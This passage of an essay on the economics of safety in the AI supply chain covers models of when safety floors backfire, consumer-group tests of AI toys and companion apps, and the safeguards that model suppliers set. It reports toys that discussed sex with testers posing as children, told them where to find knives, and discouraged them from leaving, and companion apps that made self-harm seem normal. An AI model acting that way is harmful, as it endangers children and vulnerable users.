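| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.4 lowers safety more than a floor of 0.49, because the deployer does only what the rule requires. A floor of 0.3 doesn't lower safety, because the supplier earns 0.1875 by contributing and would earn only half of 0.3, or 0.15, by not contributing. The supplier stops contributing once the floor passes 0.375, so the worst floor in this example is just above that and lowers safety by about a quarter.

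In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will inspect the food.

### Why both firms can gain from a rule

Without a rule, each firm invests too little in safety because half of the revenue from its safety work goes to the other firm. Their combined profit is highest when each adds 0.5 to safety. A minimum safety level of 0.5 for the supplier and 1 for the deployer doubles safety and raises each firm's profit by a third.

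The firms can't reach this outcome just by each promising to add 0.5. If the supplier kept its promise, the deployer would earn 0.25 by keeping its own but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. That would leave the supplier with 0.125, less than if neither had promised anything. A supplier that foresees this won't add 0.5. The two floors solve this by making both promises binding. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest it may be why some companies ask for regulation.

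A strict floor on the deployer alone can also double safety. With a floor of 1, the supplier has to add 0.293, because otherwise the deployer would lose money and quit. But the deployer makes no profit, and the firms together spend 0.586 on safety. In this example, regulating both firms achieves the same safety for 0.5 and leaves the deployer with a profit.

### How general is the backfiring result?

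Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some floor just below the unregulated level of safety backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The possible damage grows with the supplier's share. If the supplier gets 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If it gets 80%, a floor of 0.31 backfires and lowers safety by 38%.

Safety can still fall if the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the floor. With a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises their combined profit gives the supplier 87.75% of the revenue. Each firm then adds 0.245, so safety falls to 0.49, and the deployer earns nothing.

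A fuller version of the model lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues show that some floors on the deployer still backfire if the firms would have invested in both without a rule. If the firms would have invested only in performance, no floor can backfire, because safety starts at zero and cannot fall.

The harm a weak floor can do therefore depends on how much customers pay for safety. If they paid a tenth as much as in the example, unregulated safety would be 0.05, and a floor could lower it by at most about 0.0125. In a market like trucking, where shippers have little reason to pay for safety, there is little voluntary effort for a weak floor to displace.

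It also seems odd that a regulator would choose a floor below the level firms already reach, but this could happen by accident if one floor covers many kinds of product. A floor that is strict for a cheap companion app could be weak for a medical app.

A safety floor in one sector can also lower safety in another. Suppose the supplier sells to a medical deployer and a legal deployer on the same terms as before. With no floor, the supplier adds 0.5 because it collects revenue from both. Each deployer adds 0.25, so both products have a safety of 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.7 for the medical product only, the supplier does best by cutting its contribution to 0.25. Safety then falls to 0.7 for the medical product and to 0.5 for the legal product, which has no floor.

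### Deployers that compete and pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion with a model in which one supplier serves several competing deployers. Its example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If one agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, that agency loses money through fines or damage to its reputation, while the supplier pays nothing.

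Both the supplier and the deployers can pay for safety training, which makes accidents rarer. The amount of training that a deployer wants its product to have had is

*k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*

where

- *b* is the accident cost per unit sold that training can reduce,
- *β* is how quickly that cost falls as training increases (if *β* is 1, doubling the training halves the cost),
- *λ* is the price of one unit of training, such as one more example for the AI to learn from, and
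- *A* is how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its costs. If its cost per unit sold rises by 0.01, its profit falls by 0.01 times *A*.

The formula gives the amount of training at which one more unit would save the deployer exactly what it costs. When *β* is 1, *k_m* is the square root of *bA/λ*, so a deployer whose accidents become four times as expensive wants twice as much training. The deployer counts the supplier's training towards this target. If *k_m* is 10 and the supplier's training is worth 4 units to the deployer, the deployer adds 6 of its own.

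Competition affects the result through *A*:

*A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))*, where *q = (1 − a − w)/(2 + γ(m − 1))*

Here *m* is the number of deployers, *M* is the size of the market and *q* is roughly how much each deployer sells to each customer. Substitutability, *γ*, measures how similar the deployers' products are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most any customer would pay for a unit is 1, *w* is the cost of running the AI model, and *a* is the remaining cost with a perfectly trained model. So a deployer could earn at most 1 − *a* − *w* on a unit.

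The table sets *γ* to 0.8, 1 − *a* − *w* to 0.5, and *M* and *β* to 1. Tsoy also derives the values of *A* that would lead deployers to choose the level of safety that maximizes total industry profit and the level that maximizes "market welfare", which is industry profit plus customers' gains from buying the product.

| Deployers | *A* in the market | *A* that maximises industry profit | *A* that maximises market welfare | Target for safety training, compared with two deployers |
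|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.128 | 0.242 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.077 | 0.177 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 22% |

Increasing the number of deployers from two to ten lowers each deployer's safety target by 38%. Each deployer sells about 70% less, so a safer chatbot prevents fewer accidents for that deployer but still costs the same to train. The cost of avoidable accidents per unit sold rises by 60%.

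Yet ten deployers train their products more than would be best for the industry's total profit or for market welfare. Safer products have lower costs, which helps a deployer take customers from its rivals. The deployer's gain comes mostly at their expense, so the industry's total profit would be higher with less training. With only two deployers, the market provides less safety than would be best for market welfare.

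This partly answers the warning in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects. In Tsoy's model, more competitors do reduce each firm's safety work, but whether this is underinvestment depends on which harms the benchmark includes.

The calculation is least reliable for very fragmented markets. Its approximation works only if avoidable accident costs and the savings from using AI are small. With these numbers, the two together must be far below 0.3 for two deployers, 0.07 for ten and 0.0075 for 100. They would have to be even smaller for a market with as many small firms as trucking.

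### The supplier's reward for safety

The supplier in Tsoy's model benefits from safety because deployers will pay more for safer AI. But it pays for training before bargaining over fees, and by then it can't take the money back. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and deployers pay a subscription, the supplier keeps only half of what the training saves them. If they pay per unit of use and there are ten deployers, it keeps about a third. The supplier therefore often invests less than would be best for the industry.

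This may make safety more expensive without making products less safe. Suppose ten deployers each have a safety target of 10 units, and the supplier's training provides 4 units to each of them. Each deployer adds the other 6, for a total of 60. If the training provided 6 units, each deployer would add 4, for a total of 40, and every product would be just as safe.

More training by the supplier improves safety only once it exceeds the deployers' own targets. This can happen in a market with many deployers, because one round of training by the supplier improves all of their products. The deployers then do no safety training of their own, and the safety of their products depends on the supplier.

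### Harm that the firms don't pay for

Tsoy's market welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers. An appendix adds it, counting only harm that firms' fines don't already cover. The value of *A* that would be best for society becomes

*A_w = A_mw + Mqb_c/b − Mqa_c/(1 − a − w)*

where *A_mw* is the market welfare figure from the table, *b_c* is the harm per unit sold that training can reduce, and *a_c* is the harm that remains however much training the product gets.

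With ten deployers and no unavoidable harm, the new term reverses the result once *b_c* is more than about 41% of *b*. If consumers bear as much of the avoidable accident cost as the deployer does, the deployer's target is 15% too low. The judgment-proof carrier in the earlier example had $800,000 at stake in a $5 million crash, so other people bore 5.25 times as much of the loss as the carrier and its insurer did. At that ratio, a deployer's target is 51% too low.

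Unavoidable harm has the opposite effect. Safer chatbots lower deployers' costs, so deployers sell more, and each extra sale causes some harm that training can't prevent. If that harm were 0.1 per unit, the best value of *A* for ten deployers would fall by about 0.011. This is a reason to use less AI rather than to make products more dangerous, but in this calculation society can choose only the amount of training.

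The same formula could include harm to people who never bought the product, as long as the harm grows with sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people using AI systems to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims usually aren't the deployer's customers.

### Why the models disagree about weak floors

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
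| Deployers | One, or several in separate fields | Several that compete |
| Cost of accidents | Not modelled; safer products earn more | Deployers pay |
| Supplier's pay | A share of revenue, agreed before it invests | A fee, bargained after it invests |
| Deployer's response if the supplier does less | Adds the same as before, unless a floor applies | Makes up the difference |
| Enforcement | Perfect | Perfect |

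Tsoy finds that a floor below the deployers' target has no effect. If deployers want 10 units of training and the rule requires 9, they still aim for 10. A floor of 12 raises safety to at least 12, and the supplier never responds by investing less. A very strict floor could still lead deployers to stop using AI.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simple quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of competition and bargaining. But the most important difference seems to be how a deployer reacts when the supplier cuts back. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer always adds 0.25, so a supplier that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor removes that loss by forcing the deployer to fill the gap. Tsoy's deployers fill the gap even without a rule, so a weak floor gives the supplier no new opportunity to cut back.

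The timing of payment also affects whether a safety floor backfires. Suppose the supplier and deployer in the first example agree on a flat fee after the supplier has done its work, and the fee splits the remaining gain equally. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from its own safety work, so it adds 0.5. The supplier adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875, and total safety is 0.75. If a regulator then sets a floor of 0.7 on the deployer, a supplier that adds nothing earns only 0.105, because the deployer has less left to share. The supplier therefore still adds 0.25, and safety stays at 0.75. This example has a single deployer and quadratic costs, so competition isn't needed to prevent backfiring.

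Neither payment scheme fits the dental chatbot company very well. A three-person firm that pays per reply probably accepts the supplier's listed price. That price is fixed in advance, as in the model where floors backfire, but the supplier doesn't receive half of the deployer's earnings.

It is also unclear how well a small deployer could replace a supplier's safety work. The deployer can test its chatbot's answers about painkillers, but may not be able to find or fix a weakness in the underlying AI model. Laufer makes a similar point in Fast Company Middle East. If deployers can't make up for safety work that suppliers don't do, Tsoy's reassuring result is less plausible.

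Both models also assume that a deployer's safety work never makes the product less safe than the supplier left it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adapting an AI model to perform better can make it less safe. A deployer could therefore cause harm by adapting the model, as well as by doing too little safety work.

### If deployers are judgment-proof

Several of Tsoy's results depend on deployers paying for their accidents, which judgment-proof deployers can't fully do. If a deployer, like the carrier in the earlier example, bears only 16% of the avoidable cost, its target for safety training is 40% of what it would be with full liability (when *β* is 1).

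*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* reaches a similar result. As the share of the harm that deployers pay for falls towards zero, so does the effort they put into checking what AI systems do.

In Tsoy's model, doubling the avoidable cost of accidents to the deployer raises its safety target by about 41%. But larger fines would not solve the problem, because a deployer that can't pay the existing fines has no reason to respond to larger ones.

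Moving liability to the supplier might help when deployers are judgment-proof, although Tsoy finds that it makes no difference when firms are solvent. If a regulator shifts part of the existing accident cost from solvent deployers to the supplier, the supplier charges higher fees, and everyone's safety work and profit stay the same. But a judgment-proof deployer leaves most of the cost with victims. Making the supplier pay it would force the two firms to account for it when they bargain. If the deployer had been paying 16% of the accident cost and the supplier now paid the rest, the target for safety training would be about 2.5 times as high, ignoring any fall in sales.

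This works only if the supplier can see what the deployer does. In Tsoy's version with supplier liability, the firms bargain over the deployer's safety training as well as the fee. A supplier with thousands of small customers may not be able to check them all, much as a freight broker struggles to judge a carrier with one truck. If many accidents are unavoidable, making suppliers pay more in total could also reduce everyone's profit and their incentive to invest in safety.

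Floors depend on enforcement, not on who pays for accidents. Tsoy assumes good audits and large enough fines, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties. Under the 0.49 floor, a deployer earns 0.0049 if it complies and 0.0625 if it ignores the rule and adds only 0.25. To deter this, the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.0576, almost 12 times the profit from complying, and a firm with no other assets might be unable to pay it.

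If the supplier expects the deployer to cheat, it has no reason to cut back, because it would earn only 0.125 by adding nothing. The floor then has no effect. The worst outcome occurs when the supplier trusts the rule and the deployer ignores it. Safety then falls to 0.25, half its level without the rule. The deployer would be tempted to cheat even under the floors that benefit both firms, since cheating could raise its profit from 0.25 to 0.3125.

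### Catastrophes and missing data

Neither model covers catastrophic harm. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as something customers pay for and do not model accidents. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes and assumes that accident costs are small and grow in proportion to use. A single disaster could cost far more than every firm in the market is worth, so even a large supplier would be judgment-proof.

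*Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models disasters for firms that are developing more capable AI and can either race or pause. Two equally advanced firms pause when their AI is only slightly more capable than safety methods can handle, but race when it is far beyond that point. Faster progress on safety makes pausing more likely but doesn't rule out a race. The firms care about a disaster only because of what they themselves would lose. The model doesn't include deployers' choices about safeguards.

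Nobody has tested either supply-chain model on data. In early 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* noted that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the backfiring model is not a measurement of any existing law. To test that model, a researcher would need to know how much suppliers spent on safety before and after a rule that applied only to deployers. It would also help to know whether deployers do more safety work when a supplier does less, since the two models differ most on this point.

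## AI toys and companion apps built on other firms' models

AI toys provide some of the best evidence of how small deployers behave. A typical AI toy is a stuffed animal with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. When a child talks to it, a model from a supplier such as OpenAI writes the reply. Consumer groups have tested some of these toys more than once, so we can see which companies took precautions from the start and which improved after a bad result. Companion apps, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, are a useful second case because some of their makers are much larger.

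### A crowded market with unknown margins

China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, an annual report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). A coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Neither count shows how many companies sell more than a handful of toys.

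A toy company can get access to an AI model more easily than a trucking company can buy a truck. PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five suppliers. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. A company still has to make and ship the toy, which is evidently harder than building the chatbot.

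It is harder to tell whether these companies have thin margins. There seem to be no public profit figures for small toy makers such as FoloToy, Curio and Alilo, whose products PIRG tested.

The way these companies charge gives some idea of their incentives. The maker sells a toy once but pays for the model every time a child talks to the toy. Suppose a $99 toy costs $60 to make, ship and sell, and the model costs $1 a month. The company can run the toy for 39 months before losing money on it. If the company adds a second model to check every reply, for another 50 cents a month, that falls to 26 months. A company that charges only once therefore has a reason to skip the check, and it earns more if the child stops using the toy sooner.

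A subscription makes the check easier to afford. In 2025 FoloToy was introducing one at $4.90 a month, so the check would cost about a tenth of the fee. But a company with subscribers earns more if children stay attached to the toy. Miko, which makes a small robot on wheels, charged $14.99 a month for extra content. In PIRG's tests, the Miko 3 robot sometimes discouraged users from leaving, and its screen suggested stories that only subscribers could open.

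Some small AI companies lose money on purpose while investors pay for their growth, which affects safety differently from a thin margin. Suppose a start-up has $5 million in the bank and spends $250,000 a month. It can afford $20,000 for safety tests, and it has far more to lose in court than a carrier with four trucks. But if the tests delay its launch by two months, it uses up a tenth of its money before it earns anything. I expect such a company to skimp on testing time more than on equipment.

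### What PIRG's testers found in Kumma

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. When PIRG tested it in 2025, it used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although owners could choose another model. PIRG also tested Curio's Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, and the $199 Miko 3. A fourth toy, the $97 Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough to test.

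The testers asked about dangerous objects, drugs, violence and sex, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In short exchanges about drugs or sex, it usually gave some information and then tried to change the subject. In longer conversations, it discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced new sexual topics without being asked. When the testers switched to a model from the French company Mistral, Kumma explained step by step how to light a match.

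The testers acknowledged that a child probably wouldn't ask these questions in the same way. The rocket and the robot still did much better on them. Both refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects, but both suggested where to find plastic bags, and the robot also suggested where to find matches.

Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket probably also used an OpenAI model. If it did, two toys with the same price and the same supplier had very different safeguards. This is decent evidence that a company can include safeguards in a $99 toy. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that Curio made money on each rocket instead of spending its investors' money.

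One of the robot's protections may have saved money. The Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts, so a conversation couldn't gradually drift toward sex. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its own safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A short memory also gives the model less text to process, and suppliers usually charge by the amount of text. Like a truck's speed limiter, this safety feature can reduce running costs, but it makes the toy less engaging.

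### Back on sale in less than two weeks

PIRG published its results on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy said it had suspended sales of all its products and was carrying out a safety audit. But when the news agency AFP checked the company's website during the supposed suspension, customers could still buy Kumma for $99, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. The website listed the bear as now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

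FoloToy resumed sales less than two weeks after PIRG's report. It said it had spent a full week on review and testing, and had strengthened its content moderation. It also boasted that it was the only one of the three companies to suspend sales, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*, but the other two had less to fix.

Reporters could not establish which model the bear used next. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's web portal offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Gizmodo found that the company's website still listed GPT-4o, while Engadget found no model named in the bear's new listing. OpenAI did not confirm that it had restored access, and later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

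FoloToy may have advertised a model it wasn't using. Landymore also suggests that it could have opened a new OpenAI account under a different name, much as a chameleon carrier re-registers with FMCSA. Either way, a parent had no reliable way to find out which model the bear used.

FoloToy's bear, Kumma, got safer. When PIRG retested it in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. In another test in 2026, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, which suggests that FoloToy had done more than block the topics in the published report.

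FoloToy probably could have afforded this work before it started selling the bear. If ten employees who each cost $2,000 a week had spent the whole week on the audit, it would have cost $20,000, or the revenue from about 200 bears. The real cost may have been lower. Landymore thinks most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If so, the supplier had done the safety work and FoloToy only had to change a setting.

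Before PIRG's report, FoloToy had little financial reason to prevent the failures. Most parents would never have seen them, since they were worst after a long conversation on a subject few children would raise. OpenAI says it monitors its services for violations, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings.

### Some toys improved and others didn't

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. The table compares five of them with PIRG's tests in late 2025:

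| Toy | Tests in late 2025 | Tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Explicit about sex in long chats; said where to find knives | Cut off inappropriate conversations |
| Miko 3 (Miko) | Refused most questions; sometimes discouraged users from leaving | Less likely to protest when users left; owners could turn off the chatbot |
| Grok (Curio) | Refused most questions | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
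| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Explicit about sex | Explicit about sex again; said where to find knives and bleach |
| AI Panda (GoLabs) | Not tested | Explicit about sex; gave a ten-point list of places to find knives |

Bad publicity seems to have worked on FoloToy but not on Alilo. In December 2025 a spokesperson for Alilo assured NBC News that a "rigorous and detailed review" was under way. A year later PIRG concluded that any changes Alilo had made were not enough. FoloToy had a stronger reason to act, because OpenAI had suspended it and its bear had attracted worldwide attention.

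More expensive toys were not reliably safer, as the $120 panda failed while the $99 bear passed. Two of the seven toys gave sexually explicit answers, but seven toys are too few to show precisely how common the problem is. Even if PIRG had picked them at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%.

Testers also have different standards. In January 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media tested three AI toys, the Miko 3, Curio's Grem and Bondu. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". Yet Miko says PIRG's 2026 report found its safeguards the most consistent. Common Sense Media also counted risks such as emotional attachment, which a toy can create even if it refuses to answer questions about knives. The 27% figure comes from a safety test, so the rate in ordinary play could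 be much lower.

Retailers have started to exclude AI toys, as freight brokers have excluded carriers. In early December 2026 the advocacy group Fairplay announced that Amazon had removed most AI toys for children. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the removed toys included dozens that PIRG and NBC News had identified in testing. One was a plush cat that described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Amazon may also have been preparing for temporary bans on some of these toys in California and New York.

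Amazon removed toys from Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Miko's robot was removed despite its better safeguards. Better safeguards may help toys stay on sale in future, because Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys. Walmart says it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements.

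A retailer's checks also have gaps. Many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. Choosing that setting costs a seller much less than making the toy safe for a three-year-old. A company that fails Amazon's checks can also sell from its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma.

### Companion apps in a crisis

Companion apps do worse than general-purpose models when users are suicidal. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI, tested both under the same conditions. The companion apps averaged 15.1 "red flags" per trial, including making self-harm seem normal and moving the user closer to it, compared with 5.0 for the general models. The apps showed these two behaviours much more often when the user had gone from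 thinking about suicide to planning it, when a bad reply is most dangerous.

This comparison covers kinds of product, not sizes of company. Replika, one of the largest and oldest companion apps, has had over 30.7 million downloads, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). It has about 542,000 monthly users, less than 2% of its downloads, so its maker has a strong incentive to keep its remaining users.

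The need to keep users may explain more of the problem than thin margins do. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found game-like rewards, erotic content and many "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Features like these can increase the time or money people spend on an app, while a safeguard that interrupts an intense conversation can reduce it.

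A thin margin can even make that kind of safeguard more attractive. Suppose two apps each charge $10 a month, of which one keeps $8 as profit and the other keeps $1. Each could adopt either of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Monthly cost to the high-margin app, per subscriber | Monthly cost to the low-margin app, per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| A second model checks every reply, for 50 cents | $0.50, or 6% of profit | $0.50, or 50% of profit |
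| The app stops role-play and offers a crisis line, and 10% of subscribers cancel | $0.80, or 10% of profit | $0.10, or 10% of profit |

If stopping the role-play saved each company 60 cents per subscriber in expected legal costs, the low-margin company would gain and the high-margin company would lose. The low-margin company might be judgment-proof and so save less than 60 cents, but it would still gain if it saved more than 10 cents. Low margins therefore make it harder for a company to afford safeguards that cost money to run, but they also reduce the profit it loses when a safeguard drives customers away.

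### Large companies have shipped unsafe chatbots too

OpenAI builds its own models and has far more money than any small toy maker, but its products have also been linked to serious harm. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT, is suing the company for wrongful death. OpenAI denies responsibility. *Playing Games with My Heart* also cites reports connecting deaths to the companion apps Character.AI and Chai.

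Some toy companies took precautions that larger companies in other markets did not. Common Sense Media judged the safeguards in AI toys better than those in adult chatbots such as Character.AI (Klein 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*). Curio and Miko had also added safeguards before PIRG tested their toys. Parents probably care more about what a teddy bear says to a five-year-old than adults care about what a chatbot says to them, so even small toy companies have a commercial reason to be careful.

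Mattel is a better example of a large company being cautious. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 but then delayed its plans for an AI toy (Combs, 2025). Mattel has valuable brands to protect, and it had already had trouble with a talking toy. In 2015 it released Hello Barbie, which answered children with lines that human writers had scripted. The scripting made explicit answers much less likely, but Mattel still withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

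Lists of known incidents can't show whether small companies are more dangerous, because large companies have many more users. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and another has 50,000, and each seriously harms one user in a million every year. The first would harm 500 people a year, while the second would harm one person every 20 years. Even if the small chatbot were ten times as dangerous per user, it would harm someone only once every two years, and reporters might never hear of it.

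Tests avoid this problem, but testers choose which products to examine, and they may prefer popular toys or ones that look likely to fail. None of the audits of toys and companion apps described here compares a product's safety with its maker's margin. A better study would ask every toy on a retailer's site the same questions, then compare the results with each company's size and finances. Amazon's approval process could provide the safety data if Amazon tests every applicant the same way and publishes the results. Fairplay has asked Amazon to make the process transparent, but Amazon has not yet explained how it will work.

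## Who sets minimum safeguards for AI deployers today

A small AI deployer's contract with its model supplier sets most of its minimum safeguards. Laws in Europe and some US states add duties for certain products. Insurers, app stores and retailers also set conditions, though these affect an AI teddy bear sold on Amazon more than a chatbot sold directly to dentists.

### What model suppliers require

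OpenAI used to review products before they launched. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their products. OpenAI said it would instead monitor for violations, using automated and manual methods.

The suppliers still have rules about risky uses, and these rules differ a lot. OpenAI bans tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement", but it doesn't define the phrase. For the after-hours dental chatbot in the earlier example, a dentist might have to approve every reply, or might only have to approve the chatbot's instructions once.

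Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. A qualified person must review any recommendation about a patient's treatment or medication before the patient receives it, and must have the authority to change it. The patient must also know that AI produced the advice. The chatbot could explain how ibuprofen works, because general information is exempt. But a dentist would have to review its reply before it could tell a patient with a swollen jaw how much to take, and there is usually no dentist available to do that at 11 p.m.

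Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bans developers from using its models to provide medical advice. Microsoft requires human oversight of decisions that could cause physical or psychological harm. Its April 2025 code of conduct also requires customers to test their products thoroughly and continuously and to give users a way to report problems.

Human review would be the most expensive of these safeguards. If a dentist's time is worth $120 an hour and each review takes two minutes, reviewing a reply costs $4, probably hundreds of times what the model costs. A rival that ignores the rule can charge much less.

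Anthropic also has rules for models that control equipment. If the equipment could injure someone and acts without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed and force must work independently of the model, much as a truck's speed limiter works independently of the driver.

Suppliers can tighten or weaken their rules much faster than regulators can change theirs. OpenAI announced its latest policies on 21 October 2026 and put them into force 30 days later, while American regulators have spent eleven years on a braking rule for trucks. In 2025 Anthropic said its high-risk requirements covered only products that consumers use directly, but its current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, has no such limit.

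### Products for children

Google has the strictest rule on paper, banning developers from using its models in any product aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. But Google asked PIRG's testers for very little information when they signed up as developers, so a toy company can evade the rule by not mentioning its toy.

OpenAI lets developers serve children, but its policies forbid exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content or engaging them in sexual or violent role-play. Its business terms also require a parent's consent for minors and forbid customers from sending OpenAI personal information about children under 13. The last requirement is hard for the maker of a talking toy to meet, because a five-year-old is likely to tell a teddy bear their name and school.

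Anthropic lists safeguards that organisations serving minors should adopt, including age checks, content filters and monitoring, and says it will audit these organisations periodically. If an organisation hasn't adopted the safeguards and has a high rate of violations, Anthropic "may ask" it to adopt them, and may suspend it if it refuses or the violations continue. A new toy company could therefore launch without some of the safeguards and add them only if Anthropic noticed a problem.

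Suppliers place different restrictions on companion apps. Microsoft bans erotic and romantic chatbots for users of any age, as well as products that let users create their own chatbots without oversight. Anthropic bans erotic chats. These rules give an app that mainly offers a virtual girlfriend a strong reason to look for another supplier.

### Which filters are on by default

Suppliers train their models to refuse some requests. They may also offer filters, separate programs that score a model's input and output text and block whatever scores too high. Google's *Safety settings* explains the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers these models safe enough for most uses without them. Microsoft turns similar filters on by default for the OpenAI models it hosts.

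| | On by default | What a small deployer can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Checks for some hazardous requests; no general content filter unless the developer asks for it | Nothing to switch off in the general filter |
| Anthropic | Real-time blocks on some outputs | Blocks in a few fields, such as cybersecurity, if Anthropic approves |
| Google | Core protections only | All the adjustable filters, but not the core protections |
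| Microsoft | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, plus detection of attempts to bypass safeguards | Usually none, though it can change how strict they are |

Microsoft's customers need permission to turn a filter partly or fully off, and Microsoft considers requests only from those that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. A three-person company probably meets neither condition, so it has to keep the filter. This is a rare case in which a small firm faces a stricter rule than a large one.

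Google's terms allow it to review applications with "less restrictive safety settings". But the default for its newer models is already the least restrictive setting, so a developer who changes nothing gets no adjustable filtering. Google's core protections stay on and cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

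OpenAI gives developers a free content filter, but they have to choose to use it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also advises them to attack their own products before launch, have people review outputs, and make users log in. Most of this is advice rather than a condition of access. Because the filter is free, a thin margin is a poor reason to leave it out, but a developer might still skip it because it takes time to set up or would block conversations that users enjoy.

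If AI developers mostly keep the default settings, as truck buyers mostly keep the standard equipment, most small products on Microsoft's service would have a filter and most on Google's would not. The products on Microsoft's service wouldn't necessarily be safer overall, because the underlying models also differ in what they refuse.

A default filter can also miss the content that matters most for a particular product. By default, Microsoft's filters block only text rated medium or high severity, so they allow low-severity text, which can include sex scenes in fiction. That may suit an app for novelists, but a toy company should choose the stricter setting. None of Microsoft's four categories clearly covers telling a child where to find knives, which Kumma did. Google's "dangerous content" category might cover it, if the toy company turned it on.

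Google's filters score text by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher score than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is arguably worse. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. A small deployer that sells a Polish or Korean chatbot would need to test the filters itself.

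### How suppliers find breaches

Suppliers see far more of their customers' behaviour than truck regulators see of trucking companies', since every request passes through the suppliers' computers. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. A customer that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model. But this process currently focuses on suspicious biology and chemistry, so a teddy bear that talks about sex probably wouldn't trigger it.

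OpenAI can block a single user instead of the developer's whole company if the developer sends a code identifying each user, but these codes are optional. Google keeps paying customers' prompts and replies for a limited time to look for violations. Anthropic monitors use and can slow, limit or end a customer's access.

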